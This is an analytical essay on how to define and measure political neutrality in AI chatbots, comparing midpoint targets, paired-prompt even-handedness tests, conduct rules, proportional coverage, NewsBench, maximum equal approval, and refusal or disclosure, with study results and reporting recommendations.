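Nobody knows for certain which moral view is right, so a developer who is unsure whether collectivists or individualists are right might also choose the centre to avoid being badly wrong. The philosopher Frank Jackson's example of a doctor shows why this can make sense. The doctor can prescribe a drug that is certain to bring some relief, or one of two others. One of those two is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she doesn't know which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though she knows it is not the best of the three.

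Suppose one view is at +10 and the other at −10, the developer assigns the first a probability *p* of being right, and the harm of an error grows with the square of its size. The expected harm is then:

*p* × (10 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*) × (10 + *c*)²

If *p* is 0.5, the expected harm is 100 at the midpoint and 200 at either pole, which is a strong argument for the midpoint. In general, the best target is *c* = 20*p* − 10, so a developer who considers the first view 70% likely to be right should choose +4. The argument supports the midpoint only if both views seem equally likely.

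The value of hedging also depends on how harm grows with the size of an error. If harm is proportional to distance and *p* is 0.5, every position between the poles has the same expected harm, 10, so hedging doesn't reduce it. If harm grows only with the square root of the distance, the midpoint has an expected harm of about 3.2 and each pole about 2.2, so the midpoint is the worst position. This could happen when half-measures fail on both views. For example, if a country funds only half of a railway, it spends money that opponents wanted to save, but supporters still get no trains.

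Hedging is still a serious reason for choosing a position near the centre, but a developer who hedges has to decide how likely each view is to be right and how harmful errors in each direction would be.

### The influence of one system

A single chatbot may talk to a large share of a country's voters. If it leans to one side, it could push all of them in the same direction, which no columnist or teacher could do. A defender of the centre can argue that a company should not have that power, and that a centrist model at least pushes nobody towards either pole. This argument relies on the value judgement that citizens should form their political opinions without one company swaying them.

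Evidence on whether a lean alone has this effect is mixed. In a preregistered experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues had American voters discuss policy issues with language models. The voters moved towards the model's measured position by 3.5 percentage points on average, but this shift came entirely from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Those instructions moved opinions by more than 10 points compared with ordinary conversations. Without them, the researchers detected no persuasion, and their confidence interval ruled out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

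In contrast, Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Potter and colleagues of 935 voters, in which brief conversations with language models reduced support for Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters. Stray and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that a model can influence people even when nobody intends it to. If Aldahoul and colleagues are right, developers should worry more about advocacy than about a model's score on a questionnaire. Their experiment doesn't rule out a gradual effect on people who use a chatbot for years.

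A centrist model could also influence people. Suppose two users are at −6 and +6, and each moves a tenth of the way towards a model at zero. They end up at −5.4 and +5.4. Their average is still zero, but the gap between them is smaller, and a society of such users would have less disagreement. Some people would welcome this, while others would see it as a loss of political diversity.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that models are less persuasive when people believe they are politically biased. A reputation for neutrality could therefore make any remaining slant more persuasive.

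A developer who wants to limit a model's influence on users' opinions could measure it directly, by asking users for their opinions before and after a conversation and penalising the size of the change in either direction. This would be slower and more expensive than giving the model a questionnaire. The penalty would also need exceptions, because a person who changes their mind after learning a relevant fact has not been harmed.

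### What users accept

The most practical defence is that users accept a neutral model more readily than a slanted one. In the best-known study on this, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to compare the answers and judge which way they leaned. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 assessments by 10,007 people. PoliticsBench credits what appears to be the same study to Westwood, Messing and Lelkes.

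In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports that participants saw nearly all of the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans and Democrats both saw this slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, and models from Google and DeepSeek were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

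Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then instructed models to be neutral. Participants saw less slant in the new answers and rated them higher in quality, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Hall's later post *AI's Political Architecture* describes a repeat with models released by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant.

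That last result may be partly circular, since people who like an answer may be less inclined to call it slanted. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which answers were balanced. Each of their 7,434 American participants rated four AI responses without knowing how the researchers had produced them. Approval of the balanced responses differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average. Participants approved of balanced responses less than responses that took their own side, but the average difference was under 10%. People may therefore accept balance even if they don't all prefer it.

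These studies did not test centrist opinions, however. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the balanced responses had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged trade-offs. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a Google model's neutral answer gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that there was no consensus. A centrist answer might have recommended keeping the death penalty only for the worst murders, a position that both supporters and abolitionists could have disliked. The studies therefore support presenting both sides, but provide little evidence about whether users want a model whose own opinions lie between them.

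Even for balanced answers, users' acceptance of an answer justifies aiming for it only if public trust is what matters. Trust is a sensible aim for a company and arguably for a democracy, but it can conflict with accuracy. Hall tells Harrison that people may see an accurate answer as slanted and an inaccurate one as neutral. He calls neutrality "not a panacea" and warns that it may reinforce the status quo, which some users would see as a slant. Both studies surveyed only Americans, so they can't show what users elsewhere would accept.

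### Less partisan than the alternatives

A developer can admit that choosing the centre is a value choice and still argue, often correctly, that it is less partisan than the alternatives. A Democrat and a Republican could both accept the value "every voter should count equally" as a reason for choosing the median, whereas neither would expect the other to accept "our party is right".

Partisanship can also be a matter of degree. Fisher and colleagues compared how several models answered political opinion questions, rather than measuring their distance from a midpoint. GPT-4 gave reasonably pluralistic answers to 99.3% of the questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without being open about it on 20.81% of them. These models are now old, but the comparison shows that one model can be clearly less partisan than another even if none is perfectly neutral.

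The argument is weaker when a party occupies the centre. In a country with two parties, a centrist model may favour neither, but in Sweden it could favour the Centre Party on some issues and the Social Democrats on others. The argument is also weaker for people who mainly disagree with the whole range of established parties, such as anarchists or supporters of a theocracy. They may reasonably regard the centre as their opponents' common programme.

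A developer who relies on this defence therefore has to say which centre they chose for the model and why. "We match the median American voter of 2026 because every voter should count equally" is a value claim that members of both parties can examine. A user in Guatemala can also examine it, and can object that it doesn't count people outside the American electorate.

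## Definitions of neutrality that do not use a midpoint

A developer can define neutrality without having to defend a particular centre. Most such definitions concern how a model treats people and their views rather than where its own opinions fall on a scale. They avoid several of the midpoint's problems, but someone still has to choose what to compare, for example by deciding which two requests are opposites or which groups count as the sides.

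### Equal treatment

Philosophers usually define a state's neutrality by its intentions or by its effects, and Patten criticizes both approaches. Suppose a state gives the majority's church official status only to increase citizens' respect for the state. It doesn't intend to promote a religion for its own sake, so it is neutral by the first approach, but few members of other churches would accept that. By the second approach, almost nothing is neutral, because even basic liberties make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their followers.

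Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which depends on what the state does instead of the effects. The state violates it when its policies accommodate some conceptions of the good (ideas about how to live) more than others. In one of his examples, a local authority lets any group book a field for the team sport of its choice. Many residents want to play softball and only a few want to play cricket, so the cricketers may never have enough players for a game. The authority has treated both groups alike, even though the effects are unequal. If it taxed the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in another at 25%, the treatment would be unequal even if nobody changed their habits.

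Defining neutrality as equal input requires a way to measure inputs without looking at their effects. A philanthropist funding two projects can give each the same sum, or give whatever sums would make them equally successful. The first rule is easy to apply to money, but for a chatbot, equal input might mean equal length, equally strong evidence or equal willingness to help, and these can conflict.

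Patten acknowledges that his case for neutrality rests on a value that is not neutral: people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own conception of the good. The state does not owe neutral treatment to conceptions that would deny others that opportunity, and other important aims can sometimes outweigh its duty to be neutral. This answers one of Fisher and colleagues' arguments, that neutrality is impossible because anyone who endorses it also endorses values such as tolerance. People often act neutrally for reasons that are not neutral, as when a country stays out of a war to preserve its friendship with another country. However, Patten thinks the duty applies to governments in a way that it does not apply to individuals, so the argument would need an extra step to apply to a company.

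Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a similar test. The company gave models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives, for example about Democratic and Republican health policy. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether both replies were similarly helpful, deep and well supported. A model that defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points gets a low score. The judge also recorded refusals and whether the replies acknowledged opposing views.

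| Model (November 2025) | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95% for the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Because several models score this close to 100%, the test is better at detecting a badly uneven model than at ranking the good ones.

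A model can score high without balancing each reply. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing perspectives in only 35% of its responses and Grok 4 in 34%. A model can pass by writing two equally one-sided essays, one for each side, which is reasonable if users asked for essays. On a bipolar scale, those essays would be at opposite ends, and only their average would be near zero.

Someone has to decide which requests form a pair. This is fairly easy with two parties, but the opposite of "explain why adults should put their family first" could be a request to put career first, or friends, or oneself. The two requests can also differ in strength. A model that readily argues for slightly higher taxes on the rich but hesitates to argue for abolishing income tax might be treating the right unfairly, or it might hesitate over any radical proposal. This is the same problem as unequal item locations, but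 in prompts instead of statements. Anthropic's test also concentrated on American politics and counted every topic equally, although Anthropic notes that an ideal test might give more weight to topics that matter more to the public.

The judges applied different standards of equal treatment. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when both replies were helpful but one was noticeably clearer or more persuasive, while Claude tended to reject such pairs. GPT-5 also sometimes accepted a reply that called the issue complex without doing what the user had asked. The two judges still agreed on 92% of individual pairs, compared with the 85% agreement Anthropic found among human graders in a similar exercise. Their disagreements show that Patten's metric of inputs has to be settled in practice as well as in theory.

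### Rules of conduct

A second type of definition lists things a neutral model should not do. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) names five:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another where several legitimate views exist, unless the user asked for one side
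- refusing political questions without a valid reason.

The third rule, against a model presenting political opinions as its own, most clearly separates this approach from a midpoint. A model that recommends a fifteen-week limit on abortion may score zero on a left-right scale, but OpenAI's judge would penalise that opinion just as it would penalise one from either end.

OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The judge, GPT-5 thinking, scored each reply for bias from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The worst scores OpenAI reports for its older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged prompts produced more bias than calm ones, and strongly charged liberal prompts had the largest effect.

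Even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared to illustrate its standards did not score zero. Zero on this scale is therefore an ideal, unlike the zero of a questionnaire, which a random guesser can reach. It makes more sense to compare a model's score with that of the reference answers than with zero, but then the people who prepared those answers have set the standard.

The prompts also still have a midpoint. The five prompts on each topic range from "liberal charged" through "neutral" to "conservative charged". On immigration, the neutral prompt is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In a set on family values, the neutral prompt is "Are young moms happy?" The wording is calm, but the question singles out young mothers' happiness. "Are women without children happy?" would be just as calm but suggest a different worry, so labeling either question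 neutral means deciding which worry belongs in the middle.

Another limitation of the five rules is that OpenAI derived them from patterns it found in its models' responses. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) object in *NewsBench* that this is circular. A slant that OpenAI's staff did not recognise would not have led to a rule. Looking at real responses is still a sensible way to find common faults, and people on either side could recognise the faults OpenAI lists.

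OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because political questions are rare. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. The figure is therefore informative about the average conversation but not very informative about responses to political questions.

### Coverage in proportion

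Wikipedia asks its editors to write from a neutral point of view. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) quotes a passage from this policy that says an article is fair if the major participants in a dispute can agree that it presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits. Editors give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, rather than equal space, so a fringe theory may get a sentence or nothing.

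The audit in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* based its measurements on a version of this policy. It collected 1,394 pairs of articles on members of governments around the world and had four AI judges rate each article for bias against or in favour of its subject. The middle of this scale, defined earlier, is not a point between left and right. An article about a minister convicted of fraud could be neutral and still be unflattering.

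The judges rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased, mostly in the politician's favour. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support equality for LGBT people. Wikipedia's articles were slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality. Even Grok, which writes Grokipedia, rated it as slightly more biased than Wikipedia.

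This is good evidence about how the two encyclopedias compare, because all four judges agree on the order. The percentages are much less certain, because Claude rated 25% of the articles as neutral and DeepSeek rated 86.9%, using the same articles and definition. The researchers repeated the test on 100 article pairs without the definition, and 86.25% of the ratings did not change. They take this as a sign that a definition based on Wikipedia's policy did not favour Wikipedia. It also suggests that the judges relied largely on ideas of neutrality they already had. The researchers did not compare the ratings with those of human readers.

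Representing views "in proportion" also requires a reference point. The most prominent views on care for elderly parents differ between Indonesian and American sources, and between sources from 1990 and 2026. Choosing sources is similar to choosing a reference population, although readers of an encyclopedia can at least see which sources it used.

### Different rules for different prompts

Whether a response is neutral may also depend on what the user asked. An essay that argues only for gun control does what the user wanted if they requested such an essay, but it is slanted if they asked what the arguments about gun control are. A midpoint rule gives the essay the same score in both cases.

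Wilde and colleagues, who work with Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built *NewsBench* on this distinction. They developed its rules by interviewing senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals. An AI judge sorts each prompt by type, then applies the rules for that type. Under these rules, a model should carry out a directed request faithfully, correct the false premise in a loaded question without overcorrecting, and balance its answer to a question about values. The judge's verdict is either "approximate neutrality" or a failure.

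Experts who independently applied the rules agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on about 160 prompts and replies (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers then tested four models on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. The last column compares how many of a model's failures leaned each way, excluding those with no clear direction.

| Model (May 2026) | Replies that pass as neutral | Direction of the failures |
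|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each one right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each one right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each one right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each one left |

The two columns measure how often a model fails and how consistently its failures lean in one direction. Opus 4.7 fails less often than Grok 4.3, but its failures lean more consistently one way. An average on a left-right scale would combine frequency and direction into one number, which a model could improve by adding failures on the other side, whereas here every additional failure lowers the pass rate.

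It is also useful to have a category for failures with no clear direction. Wilde and colleagues put these in a middle category that explicitly does not mean neutral, because they may include mixed signals, subtle cases or a bias that the left-right labels don't cover.

Opus 4.7 scored 95% on Anthropic's paired prompts and 82.2% on *NewsBench*. The scores are compatible because a model can treat opposing requests alike and still accept a loaded premise. Anthropic has also found that system prompts (the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation) can noticeably affect even-handedness, and *NewsBench* gave all four models the same one. But a company that advertised only one of these scores could mislead buyers, even if it named the test.

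The rules in *NewsBench* come from people, and Wilde and colleagues concede that the rules are debatable. Forum AI recruits experts with different perspectives to keep the rules from reflecting one faction, which makes the panel a small reference population. The full decision procedure is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check, for example, how it distinguishes correcting a premise from overcorrecting it. This makes it harder to examine than Anthropic's test, for which the company published the prompts and the judge's instructions.

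### Equal approval

Stray proposes that an answer to a controversial question is neutral when the same percentage of people on each side would say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval.

Stray and colleagues later gave it a mathematical form. For each possible reply, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the approval of the two sides, from 0 to 1. A reply is on the Pareto frontier if no other reply gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral reply is the one on the frontier with the smallest |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. The table applies the rule to five invented replies.

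| Reply | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | On the frontier? | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for side 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.40 |
| Gives both cases equally | 0.66 | 0.65 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Gives both cases, with more on side 2 | 0.55 | 0.72 | Yes | 0.17 |
| Argues for side 2 | 0.42 | 0.78 | Yes | 0.36 |
| Refuses | 0.30 | 0.30 | No | 0 |

The refusal pleases both sides equally, but the second reply pleases both more, so the rule selects the second reply. A midpoint rule could not distinguish between them if a researcher scored both as zero.

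Across the study's 20 American issues, the balanced replies averaged 0.68 among participants on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. They were the most equal replies on the frontier for 60% of the issues, and no other type of reply exceeded 15%. Grok 4.1's default replies were just as even, at 0.60 and 0.61, but they reached the frontier on only 5% of the issues because other replies scored higher with both sides. GPT-5.4's default replies averaged 0.60 on the conservative side and 0.72 on the liberal side.

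These results are strong evidence that a developer can measure neutrality without locating the centre. Maximum equal approval also has an advantage over the definition mentioned in the previous section, under which a neutral model leaves users' opinions unchanged. Stray points out that training a model to have no effect on opinions would reward it for hiding good arguments. Maximum equal approval allows an answer to change people's minds, provided that both sides consider it fair.

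Someone still has to choose the sides. Stray and colleagues picked one survey question for each issue and divided people by their answers. For abortion, one group thinks it should be legal in all or most cases, and the other thinks it should be illegal in all or most cases. A supporter of a fifteen-week limit has to join one of these groups, and the rule gives that person's view no special standing. A third group could be added, and Stray suggests that three to five groups may be the practical limit. He also suggests that a group should count if many people hold its position or if the position affects many people. He calls choosing the groups perhaps the hardest part of the proposal.

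Groups of unequal size raise a separate difficulty. If 95% of a population is on one side, equal approval gives the remaining 5% as much influence on the answer as everyone else. Stray regards this protection of minorities as a merit because it shows equal respect to people with differing opinions. Stray and colleagues also allow a version in which approval is proportional to the size of each side. Choosing between the two versions is a value judgement, much like choosing between the median and the point halfway between two camps.

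A side can also gain by rating every reply lower. Suppose everyone on side 2 lowers their approval of every reply in the table by 0.15. The second reply now gets 0.66 and 0.50, a difference of 0.16, while the third gets 0.55 and 0.57, a difference of 0.02. The rule therefore selects the third reply, which says more in favour of side 2. A party can similarly move the halfway point by becoming more radical. Participants in the study rated a few replies in a survey and had little reason to rate strategically, but they might do so if they knew that their ratings would train a popular chatbot.

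Some people object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced reply about school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". Conservatives' approval of replies about abortion fell by 26% when the replies presented both sides instead of only theirs. But when the survey asked participants whether a reply was fair, instead of whether they approved of it, balanced replies scored on average at most 2% lower than one-sided ones.

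The definition also does not rule out errors that both sides share. Stray expects each side to withhold approval from an answer that omits important evidence, which would encourage accuracy. This is plausible when the omission hurts one side, but neither side would object to a false belief that both hold. The study did not test his expectation, because it covered only questions about values.

### Abstaining and disclosing

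The eight techniques that Fisher and colleagues propose as approximations of neutrality include several that do not balance anything. Four apply to a single reply:

- refusing to answer
- avoiding the question by giving related information
- presenting all reasonable views, which is close to Overton pluralism
- answering with a bias and labelling it.

Three definitions of neutrality apply to a whole AI system. The system counts as neutral if it gives everyone the same answer regardless of what it knows about them, matches each user with a model that shares their leaning, or describes its own bias openly. The last definition relies on people being able to choose among many models with different leanings.

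Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none does well on all five. Giving everyone the same answer comes closest, failing only on user agency. Refusal is clear and safe but doesn't help users. A model that refuses only one side's requests is biased as a system, even though each refusal is neutral by itself.

Disclosing a position is more honest than claiming to have none, but labelling an answer "left-leaning" still requires a scale and a midpoint from which the answer leans. A developer could avoid this by stating the view and its rival, for example "this answer assumes that children owe their parents care, which many people dispute".

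Variety among models also requires a reference point. Fisher and colleagues formalise variety as variance, which could give a higher score to a group of models that offers fewer views. Six models split evenly between −5 and +5 offer two views and have a variance of 25, while six models at −5, −3, −1, +1, +3 and +5 offer six views and have a variance of about 11.7.

### One request under each rule

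Suppose the person with an ailing father and a job offer abroad asks a chatbot, "Should I put my family before my career?" For each rule, the table shows a reply that would fit and what someone has to decide before applying the rule.

| Rule | A reply that fits | What someone has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | "Take the job, pay for a carer and fly home every month" | Whose answers set the zero |
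| Equal treatment | Any reply, if the chatbot would help equally well with a letter declining the job and a letter explaining the move to her family | Whether those two letters are a fair pair |
| Conduct | Reasons for staying and for leaving, without an opinion of the chatbot's own | Whether family duty is a political topic, and which views are legitimate |
| Coverage in proportion | The main views on duties to parents, with more space for the more prominent ones | Which country's sources determine prominence |
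| Rules by type of prompt | A balanced answer, because she asks about values | How to classify her question |
| Equal approval | The reply that people who put family first and people who put career first approve of equally, at the highest level possible | Who belongs to each group |
| Refusal | "I can't advise on personal decisions" | Which questions to refuse |
| Disclosure | "I would stay, but this assumes that children owe their parents care" | Which assumptions to mention |

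The midpoint is the only rule in the table that favours the compromise because it is a compromise. The compromise may also be good advice, which she asked for. But if family duty counts as political, a strict conduct rule would prevent the chatbot from endorsing the compromise, and equal approval would require evidence that people on both sides like it. Both sides might prefer a reply that takes their reasons seriously and leaves the choice to her.

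The rules also give different results when she rewords the request. If she writes, "I've decided to stay, so help me turn the job down," a midpoint rule would classify a good letter as collectivist and push the chatbot to mention the advantages of leaving. *NewsBench* would treat the message as a directed request and require the letter. Equal treatment would also require it, as long as the chatbot would write an equally good letter to her family if she had decided to go. If she writes, "Since decent people never leave their parents, how do I turn the job down?", the *NewsBench* rules would also require the chatbot to question the premise, while OpenAI's rules would discourage both amplifying the premise and dismissing her view.

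None of the rules identifies the most helpful reply. A good adviser would probably begin by asking how ill her father is, what he wants and whether anyone else can look after him. Those questions and a refusal both score zero on a bipolar scale, but she would find the questions far more useful. Neutrality can rule out some replies, but the developer needs other standards, such as helpfulness and accuracy, to choose among the rest.

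### What to report with a bipolar score

Researchers and companies will probably continue to publish bipolar scores, which are cheap to produce and useful for comparing models. An honest report of such a score would state:

- **The population.** Whose answers set the zero, how the researchers sampled and weighted them, and whether the zero is their mean, their median or the halfway point between two groups.
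- **The items and their locations.** The full wording, the direction and weight of each item, and how readily people at different positions agree with it. If an AI judge scored free text, the report would name the judge, print its instructions and give its scores for texts that people consider balanced.
- **The date.** When the population answered, and which version of the model the researchers tested.
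- **The spread of answers.** The standard deviation, the averages by subject, and how much the answers changed on repeated runs.
- **The refusals.** How often the model declined to answer, and the average both with refusals counted as zero and without them.
- **The reason for any target.** If someone trains or ranks models by their distance from a point, the report would name the point and give the moral or practical reason for choosing it.

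Some of this is already common practice. Anthropic's post on paired prompts reports refusal rates, describes the judges, and acknowledges that the test concentrates on the United States and weights all topics equally. The population and item locations are harder to supply because they require answers from people as well as models.

For example, suppose a chatbot averages +0.10 on 40 items scored from −2 (individualist) to +2 (collectivist). A company might publish only that figure and call the chatbot neutral. A fuller report would include a comparison with adults surveyed in India in early 2026, who averaged +0.60 on the same items with a standard deviation of 0.50. The chatbot is one standard deviation more individualist than that average. The report would also include the chatbot's 6 refusals, which would lower its average to about +0.09 if counted as zero. Finally, it would give the standard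 deviation of the chatbot's answers, 1.6, and include the topics on which it took strong positions, favouring family duty on the care of parents and independence on careers. The woman with the job offer would learn more from those positions than from the average.
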